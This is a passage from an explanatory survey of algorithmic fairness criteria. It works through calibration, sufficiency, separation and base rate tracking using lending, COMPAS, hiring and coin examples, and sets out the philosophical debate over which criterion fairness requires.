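One response to the conflict is to keep calibration and require something weaker than separation. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) equalize a single error measure across groups, such as the average score of people who have the outcome. They make predictions worse in the group with the smaller error by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of its members with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people chosen at random from the group have the outcome at the base rate on average.

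Suppose the lender wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups. They average 0.68 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2. The lender could match the averages by giving everyone in group 1 a score of 0.5, the group's base rate, but it would then be ignoring all 100 of that group's files. If group 2's repayers averaged 0.59, the lender could ignore about half of group 1's files, chosen by coin toss, and give those people a score of 0.5. If group 2's repayers averaged less than 0.5, the lender couldn't match the averages by ignoring files, because the average calibrated score of a group's repayers can't be lower than the group's base rate.

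Equalizing one error between the groups also widens the gap in the other. When everyone in group 1 scores 0.5, the gap in error between the two groups' defaulters grows from about 0.085 to 0.265. Pleiss and colleagues prove that the original impossibility result applies again if two different weighted sums of the errors must be equal across groups.

They tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income:** They equalized the average error for high earners between women and men, but this widened the gap in the error for everyone else.
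- **Heart disease:** They counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted costs for middle-aged and older patients were already nearly equal, so the method changed little.
- **COMPAS:** They could not equalize false positives between Black and white defendants. Doing so would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the base rate.

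Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and that it ignores information about people chosen at random. They prove that no other calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors, though one might spread the burden differently. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose one goal, or to collect information that improves predictions for the group with the larger errors.

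### Weakening calibration to Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart still require groups to have equal average scores among people with the same outcome, but they weaken calibration. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. If 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 25%, the scores overstate the group's overall risk and violate Spanning. Calibrated scores always satisfy Spanning, because calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, and an average lies within the range of the scores.

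Another claimed advantage of Spanning appears when it applies to every possible group. A group of one has a base rate of either 0 or 1, so Spanning requires every person's score to be exactly right. Sufficiency for every possible group would still allow a score of 0 for everyone who reoffends and 1 for everyone who does not.

Spanning does escape the impossibility theorem, but the simplest example is a weak one because its score sorts people perfectly. The example has two groups of three people, with base rates of 1/3 and 2/3. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3. This score therefore also satisfies sufficiency and full separation, and only its numerical values are wrong. The seven-person example is better because its score misses half the cases.

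Spanning is too weak to preserve the main attraction of sufficiency, that the same score means the same thing in each group. If we score approvals as 1 and refusals as 0, any lender that approves someone and refuses someone in each group satisfies it. The lottery that equalized the lender's error rates therefore satisfies it, although the borrowers it approved in group 1 were more likely to repay than those in group 2. Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak on its own and propose it only as one necessary condition among others.

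### Outcomes with more than two values

Independence still conflicts with sufficiency when there are three or more possible outcomes, because the first proof applies to each outcome in turn. The other conflicts become less strict.

With two outcomes and groups whose base rates differ, independence and separation conflict unless the score is useless. A group's approval rate is FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is the share of the group that repays, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If the groups have the same approval rate and the same error rates but different values of p, TPR must equal FPR, so the decision is unrelated to repayment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* shows that this need not hold with more outcomes. Suppose that borrowers repay early, repay on time or default. The same share of each group defaults, but more members of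 group 1 repay early. A lender that treats both kinds of repayer alike can predict defaults fairly well and still satisfy independence and separation, because the groups differ only in when they repay, which the lender ignores. The paper's general condition is that the differences between the groups' outcomes must cancel out in the classifier's predictions. It describes this as very unlikely in practice unless someone designs for it.

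Sufficiency and separation can also hold together without perfect prediction. In Benger and Ligett's example, each person flips three coins, which land heads with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, which has eight possible values, and the predictor outputs only the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads in either group. Sufficiency holds because, in both groups, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. For example, each of the three sequences with two heads has probability 1/3 among people with two heads. The predictor is still imperfect because one or two heads could come from any of three sequences.

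*Rethinking Fairness Metrics* proves that the conflict returns if some prediction can occur with every outcome and is made in a group whose mix of outcomes differs from the overall mix. Under separation, each outcome leads to that prediction at the same rate in every group, and under sufficiency, people with that prediction have the same mix of outcomes in every group. By Bayes' rule, all groups must then have the same mix of outcomes, which contradicts the assumption that one group differs. In the coin example, no prediction meets the condition, because a person with two heads cannot have flipped three tails.

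### Longer checklists

Matsui Smola and Smola's "Pokémon theorem", named after the game's slogan "Gotta catch 'em all", limits how far a regulator can avoid choosing among criteria by adding more tests. The basic version covers criteria that require some average, such as the approval rate, to be the same in both groups. If the groups' features have different distributions, then however many of these criteria the groups satisfy, they violate another. Unlike the earlier theorems, this holds even when base rates are equal.

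Groups can pass a test and still differ. Suppose the only criterion is equal average income, and applicants earn 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000. If we replace 20 middle earners in a group with ten low earners and ten high earners, the group's size and average income stay the same, but its incomes are more spread out. More generally, with m criteria and m + 2 types of applicant, keeping the group's size and all m averages fixed gives m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknowns, so some change to the group satisfies all of them.

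Calibration amounts to infinitely many criteria, one for every way of weighting the scores, but all of them use only the score and the outcome. So two groups can match on every criterion and still have different features, which is why the auditor in the redlining example had to look at the files.

Matsui Smola and Smola call the remaining difference "residual unfairness", but the proof does not show that the difference is unfair. Groups can differ in ways that have no bearing on a loan, and Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. The theorem also applies only when the features have infinitely many possible values, because a finite list of criteria can cover a finite number of types. In practice, a few well-chosen criteria may capture most of the difference. In their experiments, capturing 90% of it (on a squared scale) took 12 criteria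 for men and women in census income data, 30 for white and non-white Californians, and two for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data.

### From impossibility to choice

Stewart and colleagues conclude that Base Rate Tracking and equalised odds cannot both be necessary for fairness. The same reasoning applies to sufficiency paired with either separation or independence. It relies on the non-mathematical premise that an imperfect predictor can be fair to groups with different base rates. Someone who rejects this premise can hold that every criterion is necessary for fairness and accept that all such predictors are unfair in some way. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this view when they observe that, outside the special cases, any set of risk scores can naturally be criticised as biased.

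The theorems give no reason to prefer one criterion over another. The maker of one score can excuse its unequal error rates as the result of calibration and different base rates, and the maker of another can excuse a score that means different things in different groups as the result of equal error rates and different base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which criterion to give up, and Benger and Ligett say that mathematics alone cannot settle such questions. To give up separation rather than sufficiency, we need a reason to think that unequal error rates do not in themselves wrong anyone, or that they wrong people less than scores whose meaning depends on the group.

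## Philosophical arguments that fairness requires sufficiency

Philosophers who would keep sufficiency and give up separation argue that it is unfair to people if the meaning of their score depends on their group, but that unequal error rates alone are not unfair. They support the first claim by appealing to what someone who sees a score can infer from it. They support the second mostly with invented examples in which a prediction seems fair even though it is wrong more often for one group than for another.

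### The same-meaning argument

Suppose a university scores applicants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to graduate, and among those who score 7, 70% of men graduate but 60% of women do. An admissions officer who doesn't know this will overrate the women with a 7 or underrate the men. If the officer does know, they have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score, as Fleisher points out in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Pleiss and colleagues had the same worry about judges and race.

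If the score satisfies sufficiency, the officer can ignore the applicant's sex without making worse forecasts. Many authors, including Hellman (2020) in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, express this by saying that the score "means the same thing" in each group.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains why misjudging people in this way is unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose a judge deciding whom to detain before trial thinks that detaining someone needlessly is four times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to a new arrest. She should then detain people whose risk is at least 80%, the point at which the two expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Now suppose that a score of 8 corresponds to a risk of 80% for white defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and that she detains everyone with an 8 without knowing this. Detention is then needless for 20% of the white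 defendants with that score and 40% of the Black defendants.

A threshold of 60% would be right only if needless detention were 1.5 times as bad as a mistaken release. The judge is therefore acting as if needless detention mattered less than half as much for Black defendants as for white defendants. In Long's view, this is no different from openly setting the threshold for detention at a score of 6 for Black defendants and 8 for white defendants.

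Long qualifies the argument by granting that different thresholds may be justified if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, and that a miscalibrated score could then produce the right thresholds by accident. Calibration is also not enough to make a procedure fair, as the example of the redlining lender showed.

### Hu's reference-class objection

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that we can't infer what a particular person's score means from calibration within one of them. In Hu's example, eight equally sized groups all have a risk score of 8. The table gives the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs.

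| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk for both races, both age groups and every combination of race and age. But it corresponds to a 92.5% risk for men and a 67.5% risk for women.

Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, and 70% if we group her by all three. Jamal, a Black man aged 35, also has a score of 8. His score corresponds to the same risk as Emily's if we group them by race or by age, but not if we group them by sex.

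This is an instance of the reference class problem, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so we need a reason to choose one of them when estimating its probability. Hu argues that the same-meaning argument assumes an answer to this problem. If calibration by race determines what everyone's score means, then, implausibly, race must be the right class for everyone, and nothing else we learn about Emily, such as her sex or a disability, should change our estimate of her risk.

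Even if scores mean the same thing "on average", we still need a reason to apply the average for white people with an 8, which is 80%, to Emily. Checking calibration in more groups makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't provide that reason. Hu adds that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated in every possible group, as we saw earlier with sufficiency.

That last claim depends on groups that nobody can identify until the outcomes are known. If we count only groups we can identify in advance, an imperfect score can be calibrated in all of them, as long as it equals the exact risk for every combination of the features that define them. Few real scores come close to this, so the objection still applies to them.

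Hu also argues that the same-meaning argument is useful only in a narrow range of circumstances. To use it, we have to know that the score is calibrated within the right class for each person. But if we had a general method for finding those classes, we could look up each person's risk directly and wouldn't need to be reassured about the score.

### Can the same-meaning argument be repaired?

A defender might say that the argument was only about groups, and that an 8 means the same for women as a group as for men as a group. Hu replies that algorithms score individuals, and that no one has a further score "as a woman". A guarantee about groups also loses most of its appeal, because it does little for Emily to learn that the average white person with her score has the same risk as the average Black person with that score.

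In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to people *in virtue of* their group membership, a question that falls between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals in general. If a risk score of 8 signals different risks for Black and white defendants, he thinks using it seems to treat them differently because of their race. Hu answers that a judge who acts only on the score doesn't treat a 20-year-old white woman as a white person rather than as a woman or a 20-year-old. Sometimes we can trace an error to group membership, for example when a model has learned the majority's pattern and a small minority follows a different one. But to do so we need to know how the system works and what the groups' circumstances are, and we can't learn either from calibration statistics.

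A more modest version of the argument makes no claim about Emily's true risk. Suppose a judge knows only a defendant's score and race. If the score satisfies sufficiency for race, she can't improve her forecast by considering race, so accuracy gives her no reason to consider it. This is enough to remove the incentive that worried Pleiss and colleagues.

However, race may matter again once the judge learns something else about the defendant. In Hu's table, this happens when she learns the defendant's sex. Among men with a score of 8, the risk is 90% for Black men and 95% for white men. Among women with the same score, it is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women. A judge who sees the defendant usually knows both race and sex. The modest argument therefore supports sufficiency across the combinations of traits that the score's users can see, which is more than an audit by race alone would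 check.

Hu still thinks calibration may have some other justification and can help an auditor look for unfairness that isn't defined in statistical terms.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden asks which criteria a plainly fair prediction can violate. In the example, each person in a population is randomly assigned a coin and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method is more likely to be right.

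Room A has 12 coins with a bias of 0.75 and 8 with a bias of 0.125. Room B has 10 coins with a bias of 0.6 and 10 with a bias of 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 coins and 1 of the 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 coins with a bias of 0.6 and 4 of the 10 with a bias of 0.4 land heads. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in each room.

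| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
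| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Researchers have proposed each of these ten quantities as something a fair predictor must equalize, but all ten differ between the rooms. Since the predictor is fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only one of his eleven criteria that holds, and it would hold for any distribution of the coins, because every score equals its coin's chance of heads.

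The criteria that fail include equal PPV and equal FOR, which together make up sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. The case therefore counts against requiring sufficiency of the decisions people make with scores, but not against requiring it of the scores themselves. Even for scores, the test is easy to pass here because the two rooms have no score in common at which to compare them.

### Infra-marginality

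The base rates here are equal, although most explanations of why fairness criteria conflict begin with unequal ones. The error rates differ because the coins in room A are easier to predict. In that room, a prediction of heads is wrong 25% of the time for a 0.75 coin, and a prediction of tails is wrong 12.5% of the time for a 0.125 coin. In the other room, where the coins are 0.6 and 0.4, both predictions are wrong 40% of the time.

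Ian Ayres identified the general problem in 2002 when writing about racial disparities in policing, and researchers now call it infra-marginality. Suppose the police search everyone whose chance of carrying drugs is at least 20%. Most of the people above that threshold have a chance of about 25% in one group and about 60% in another. Searches will succeed far more often in the second group, although the police applied the same standard to both. To find out whether the standards differ, we would have to compare the marginal cases, the least suspicious people the police would search in each group. Success rates and error rates also count people far from the threshold, who can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the standard.

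Equalizing the error rates in the coin case would make the predictions worse. To reduce room B's false positive rate to room A's 30%, the predictor would have to call tails for a randomly chosen quarter of the 0.6 coins. On average, this would raise room B's false negative rate from 40% to 55%, and each new tails call would probably be wrong.

### How much the coins prove

Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and that being in a room doesn't change a person's coin, whereas race and sex can affect both what people do and what their files contain. The coin case shows only that unequal error rates don't make a predictor unfair by themselves. They may still be evidence that something is unfair.

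The case also doesn't provide a positive argument for calibration, which is just the criterion it fails to refute. Hedden supports calibration with the same-meaning argument, so Hu's objection applies to him too. The coins escape that objection because each label states the coin's exact chance, whichever group we put its owner in, but defendants and borrowers don't have such labels.

Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi object that the coin case has little to do with machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in *People are not coins*, we can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a model predicts a person's behaviour from data about other people. All four regard this as a morally different kind of prediction. They accept Hedden's argument for cases like the coins, but they think the criteria he rejects might still be necessary when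 a model predicts one person's behaviour from data about others.

Hedden has a partial answer. If the people scored by any calibrated predictor of reoffending, including one that learned from other people's records, are randomly assigned to two rooms, its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. Fleisher instead changes the example so that the coins come from a factory where all the coins in a production run have the same bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from the same run behaved. The scores now depend on data about other coins, but the predictor seems no less fair, even if society uses it as a lottery for scarce goods.

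In Fleisher's version, the record of the other coins describes each coin exactly, whereas people with the same file may have different risks. A person can reasonably object to being judged by the records of others, but the objection would be just as strong if error rates were equal. To defend separation, Viganò and colleagues would need to explain why fairness requires equal error rates when people are judged this way.

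David Gray Grant, another defender of equalised odds, revises the criterion to compare people who are equally qualified at the time of the decision, regardless of what happens to them later. Someone with a 0.6 coin has a coin that favours heads, even if it then lands tails. The predictor identifies every such coin correctly in both rooms, so Hedden's case is no longer a counterexample. Grant is concerned that social marginalisation tends to produce evidence against people who are in fact qualified.

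This makes the criterion more plausible but harder to check. In the lender's example, 16 people in group 2 had low scores and would have repaid. If everyone with a low score really had a 20% chance of repaying, the lender classified them correctly, and these 16 just happened to be the ones who would repay. If some of the 16 had a secure income that their files didn't show, the lender misclassified those applicants. The counts in the table are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the lender misclassified anyone.

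### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long argues more directly that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In the journalists' analysis of COMPAS, 44.9% of Black defendants with no new arrest had been labeled higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. A Black defendant who was mislabeled in this way might complain that his race exposed him to a greater risk of error. Long thinks the defendant would be measuring that risk wrongly. He explains why with a story about a student called Filbert.

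A teacher grades two sections of a course, each with 30 papers. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. A grade of B is right 80% of the time in both sections. But 4 of the 10 papers that deserve an A in section 2 get a B, compared with 2 of the 20 in section 1. Filbert, one of the four, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

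Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If being in section 1 would not have helped him, he has no complaint about how the sections compare. And if nobody has such a complaint, the unequal rates are not unfair to section 2.

The example is flawed because only the B grades are calibrated. Filling in the remaining papers shows that 18 of the 20 As in section 1 are correct, but only 6 of the 10 in section 2, so an A means different things in the two sections. The lender's example makes Long's point without this problem, because both of its scores satisfy sufficiency. The lender refuses a larger share of the repayers in group 2, but it would also have refused those repayers, who have weak files, if they had been in group 1.

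Long also imagines a city that uses the same risk scores to give a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, the city would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants and so refuse some of them money that it gives to white defendants with the same risk. If unequal rates were unfair in themselves, we would always have some reason to equalize them, but here we seem to have none.

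Long suspects that equal false positive rates appeal to us because they resemble a fair lottery. If we knew that 150 people were fit for a trip with 120 places, we should give each of them the same 20% chance of missing out. (Long mistakenly writes 25%.) But a judge doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble. To give those defendants equal chances across groups, she would have to use different thresholds for people who look equally risky.

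False positives can still do more damage where they are common. If a community has already lost many people to needless detention, each further case may hurt it more. Long accepts that this could justify a higher threshold for its members, though the reason would be the extra harm, not the inequality in false positive rates.

### Hiring as a counterexample

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's reasoning to argue against calibration. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex and is right about 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

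| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Qualified, but judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, and judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |

Both error rates are 10% for each sex, so separation holds. Sufficiency fails badly, because about 84% of the men the committee judges qualified really are, compared with 27% of the women.

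Social scientists often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. Such a test would find no bias here. For the committee's verdicts to indicate the same chance of being qualified for men and women, the employer would have to hire a smaller share of the women whom the committee approves, and few people would think fairness requires this. Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. An approved man might still be more likely to be qualified than an approved woman, so if miscalibration were unfair, men could complain of bias in a procedure that favours them.

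Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, it is unfair in criminal sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no difference between the two settings that explains why calibration should matter only in sentencing. The proposed differences are that sentencing uses an algorithm, harms people instead of benefiting them, relies on statistics about others, or involves the state. On the first, for instance, if a committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be odd to call only one of them unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore gives up the claim about sentencing and holds that miscalibration there is unfair unless it reflects different base rates.

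Long's argument about preferences supports the same conclusion. An unqualified man has the same 10% chance of approval as an unqualified woman, so he has no reason to wish he belonged to the other group, even though a larger share of the approved women are unqualified. But any procedure that ignores group membership passes this test, whether or not its scores satisfy sufficiency. Even the judge who misreads a score of 8 passes, provided that the score doesn't use race, because a Black defendant who scored 8 would also have scored 8 if he had been white with the same file. Long can use the test to defend unequal error rates, but needs some other argument for calibration.

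The result also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine someone in another group. In the United States, a Black defendant who had been born white would probably have had a different education, neighbourhood and job, and so a different file. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Long can set these differences aside as a matter of social justice rather than fair procedure.

The hiring case raises the same conflict as the case of the programmers who visit a technical website. An applicant's sex helps predict whether she is qualified even after the committee has read her application, so the committee cannot both ignore sex and satisfy sufficiency. Hedden was inclined to give up the requirement to ignore group membership, while Lippert-Rasmussen would give up calibration. Hedden could also reply that "qualified" is a yes-or-no verdict, for which he never required equal PPV. This reply is weaker if the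 employer sees only the verdict, because the verdict is then the score.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithmic and non-algorithmic settings differ, and admits that the argument is otherwise inconclusive. He adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness, and that miscalibration with some other cause may still be a good sign of bias.

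### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva thinks that sufficiency is neither necessary nor enough for fairness. To show that it isn't necessary, he describes an insurer that scores drivers from four groups of equal size by credit history alone.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

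The scores violate sufficiency for age. Old drivers are safer than young drivers among those who score 5%, but more dangerous among those who score 10%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these discrepancies cancel out. Both groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%. The scores therefore satisfy Eva's proposed criterion, base rate tracking, which is the weaker condition from the impossibility proofs. The idea is that an algorithm should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

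Hu doubts that the algorithm is fair. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as riskier young drivers and gains nothing from the leniency that other old drivers enjoy. Young drivers with bad credit also get scores twice as high as young drivers with good credit, although both groups are equally risky. Hu also thinks that Eva's criterion has the same weakness as the same-meaning argument. If it is about individuals, it assumes that we can infer each member's risk from the group's base rate, and if it is only about groups, it offers individuals very little. Eva has since argued, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, that the criterion is closely related to a well-known formal account of fairness to individuals.

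Eva uses a case of redlining by zip code to show that sufficiency isn't enough. But base rate tracking catches redlining only when the scores exaggerate the difference between the groups. Stewart and colleagues show that every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, so our redlining lender would pass. It would fail if, for example, it replaced the two districts' scores of 0.56 and 0.26 with 0.9 and 0.1. The groups' average scores would then be 0.74 and 0.26, a gap of 48 points, while their repayment rates differ by 18.

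Base rate tracking also has counterexamples. Fleisher reports one from Grant, in which a lender overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so safe that they all get their loans anyway. In Fleisher's own example, a city gives every house the maximum score for lead paint and treats them all, because poisoning a child is much worse than treating a house needlessly. Houses with Black owners are more likely to contain lead, so the scores violate both base rate tracking and sufficiency, but nobody has grounds for complaint.

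Fleisher also thinks that a college may fairly practice affirmative action by giving Black applicants higher scores than their chances of graduating warrant. But the same decisions could be made with accurate scores if the city treated every house regardless of its score and the college used different admission thresholds for different groups. These two cases are therefore better evidence against requiring sufficiency of decisions than against requiring it of predictions.

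### What invented cases can establish

One invented case, however unlikely, is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is always necessary for fairness, provided we agree that the case is fair. If we dealt Hedden's 40 coins at random, 20 to each room, we would get his arrangement about once in 138 billion deals. But if the risks in two real groups differed as much as the biases in his two rooms, we could hardly attribute the difference to chance, and its cause might well be an injustice.

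No invented case can show that a criterion is required everywhere, and our intuitions about simple cases may not carry over to courts and banks. Hu points out that the people in these cases usually have only one or two characteristics, such as a room or a course section, so the question of which group to place them in never arises. The choice of details also influences our judgment. Eva's insurer seems reasonable partly because the table lists only age and credit history, whereas a real insurer could look for something else that predicts accidents among young drivers.

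Authors also mean different things when they ask whether a case is fair, so two philosophers can reach different verdicts on the same case without contradicting each other. Long is concerned with procedures, Eva with groups, Hedden with people as members of groups, and Loi and Heitz with discrimination. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch 2026) separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion.

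Fleisher proposes that we use the criteria as evidence about fairness rather than as definitions of it, and that the weight of this evidence depends on what else we know. If borrowers use a credit score to judge what they can afford to repay, we would expect a fair score to indicate the same chance of repayment for Black and white borrowers, and a violation would be a reason to suspect bias. If a college's scores violate sufficiency because of affirmative action, that explanation removes the reason for suspicion. For detention before trial, Fleisher gives more weight to COMPAS's unequal false positive rates than to its calibration, because false positives put people in jail needlessly and the difference in base rates is a result of injustice. It doesn't follow that we should simply force the false positive rates to be equal, because a court could do that by raising white defendants' scores,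 which would not keep any Black defendants out of jail.

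## Choosing a criterion by what the decision does to people

If fairness depends on what happens to people, the right criterion may vary with the decision. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, defend this view with two cases. Violating sufficiency is wrongful discrimination in only one of them. The cases differ in who uses the score and how it can leave people worse off.

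Loi and Heitz take their definition of discrimination from a book by Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, someone discriminates against a person by treating them worse than others because of their race, sex or membership in another socially important group, provided that many such acts would leave the group's members worse off than other people. Hostility or contempt towards the group can replace this last condition. Both verdicts depend on whether one group ends up worse off.

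### Film recommendations

Ann and Bob use a service that scores each film by how likely they are to enjoy it. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If they have probability p of enjoying a film, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gains them 0.25 per film on average, counting the films they skip.

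The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Suppose men's scores are 0.2 too high, up to the maximum of 1, and Bob doesn't know this. He watches every film that he has a true probability above 0.3 of enjoying, including some he will probably dislike, and his average gain falls to 0.21. If his scores were too low, he would miss films he would probably enjoy.

Miscalibration does no harm if it never changes what a person decides, but people have different thresholds. A man who could instead read a book worth 0.5 to him should watch a film only if p is above 0.75. With many men using the service, almost any miscalibration will mislead someone. Loi and Heitz conclude that the service discriminates against men.

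Bob could protect himself if he noticed the pattern and subtracted 0.2 from each score. Calibrated scores would not guarantee him the same benefit as Ann, because a score of 0.5 for every film would be calibrated but useless to him. The case shows that violating sufficiency can disadvantage a group, but not that satisfying it removes the disadvantage.

Loi and Heitz add that equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose the service makes the same number of bad recommendations to men and women, but men have a 10% chance of enjoying these films and women a 40% chance. Men then lose 0.8 on average from each bad recommendation, and women lose 0.2. However, they count a recommendation as an error when the viewer was likely to dislike the film, whether or not the viewer actually did. On the usual definition, a false positive is a recommended film that the viewer dislikes, and men would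 have more of those.

### Parole

In the other case, a judge decides whether to release prisoners on parole, using a label of "high risk" or "low risk". Men and women reoffend at different rates. The label comes from a calibrated score, with a different threshold for each sex so that men and women have the same error rates. "High risk" therefore means a different chance of reoffending for men than for women, so the label violates sufficiency.

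Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. Among people who would not reoffend, the average harm equals the false positive rate, which is the same for both sexes. Neither sex is worse off, so by their definition the judge does not discriminate.

This conclusion needs another premise. Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women would reoffend, and that the false positive rate is 20% for both. The judge then needlessly imprisons 10% of all men and 14% of all women. The average harm is equal only if we leave out prisoners who would reoffend, and we need a reason to leave them out, such as that they have no claim to release.

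Ann and Bob act on their own scores, so a misleading score hurts them directly. The label affects prisoners only through the judge's decision, and the judge can adjust the thresholds to protect them. Loi and Heitz suggest that sufficiency suits systems that advise people about their own choices, while other criteria may be better when one person decides about another. The judge may still want calibrated scores to prevent crime and needless imprisonment, but Loi and Heitz regard this as a matter of overall welfare rather than fairness.

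### Deriving the criteria from benefits and claims

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, make premises like this one explicit. To choose a criterion, they would have us say how much each result is worth to the people affected, which groups to compare, what justifies giving some people more than others, and what distribution would be just. They call the feature that justifies unequal benefits the "claim differentiator", J. People with the same J have equal claims. If justice means equality, then

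E[U | J, A] = E[U | J],

where U is a person's benefit. People with equal claims must benefit equally on average, whatever their group.

In the lending example, let w₁₁ be what a loan is worth to an applicant who repays, and w₁₀ what it is worth to one who defaults. Let w₀₁ be what a refusal is worth to an applicant who would have repaid, and w₀₀ what it is worth to one who would have defaulted. We assume these values are the same in both groups.

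To derive sufficiency, let J be the decision. Approved applicants in a group have an average benefit of

PPV · w₁₁ + (1 − PPV) · w₁₀ = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) · PPV.

If repayers and defaulters benefit differently from a loan, this average is equal across groups only when PPV is. Similarly, the average among refused applicants is w₀₀ + (w₀₁ − w₀₀) · FOR, so FOR must be equal too. Equal PPV and equal FOR together are sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. To derive sufficiency for a score, let J be the score, and let the benefit be 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the rest.

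For separation, J is the outcome. The average benefit is w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × TPR for repayers and w₀₀ + (w₁₀ − w₀₀) × FPR for defaulters, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If a loan and a refusal differ in benefit for both repayers and defaulters, both rates must be equal across groups.

Independence has no claim differentiator, so everyone has an equal claim. It also assumes that a loan is worth w₁ to everyone and a refusal is worth w₀ to everyone. A group's average benefit is then w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) times its approval rate, so equal average benefits require equal approval rates.

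To apply this to the lender's 200 applicants, suppose a loan brings a benefit of 10 to someone who repays and a harm of 5 to someone who defaults, while a refusal brings a harm of 2 to someone who would have repaid and no harm to anyone else.

| People compared | Average benefit, group 1 | Average benefit, group 2 | Rate that must be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7 | 7 | PPV |
| Refused | −0.4 | −0.4 | FOR |
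| Repayers | 7.6 | 4 | True positive rate |
| Defaulters | −1 | −0.3 | False positive rate |
| Everyone | 3.3 | 1.1 | None of the standard rates |

Independence does not appear in the last row because a loan is not worth the same to everyone. If we counted every loan as 1 and every refusal as 0, the averages would be the approval rates, 0.5 and 0.2, which independence compares. We earlier counted the approval of group 1's defaulters as an error in their favour, but if default does lasting damage, those loans leave them worse off.

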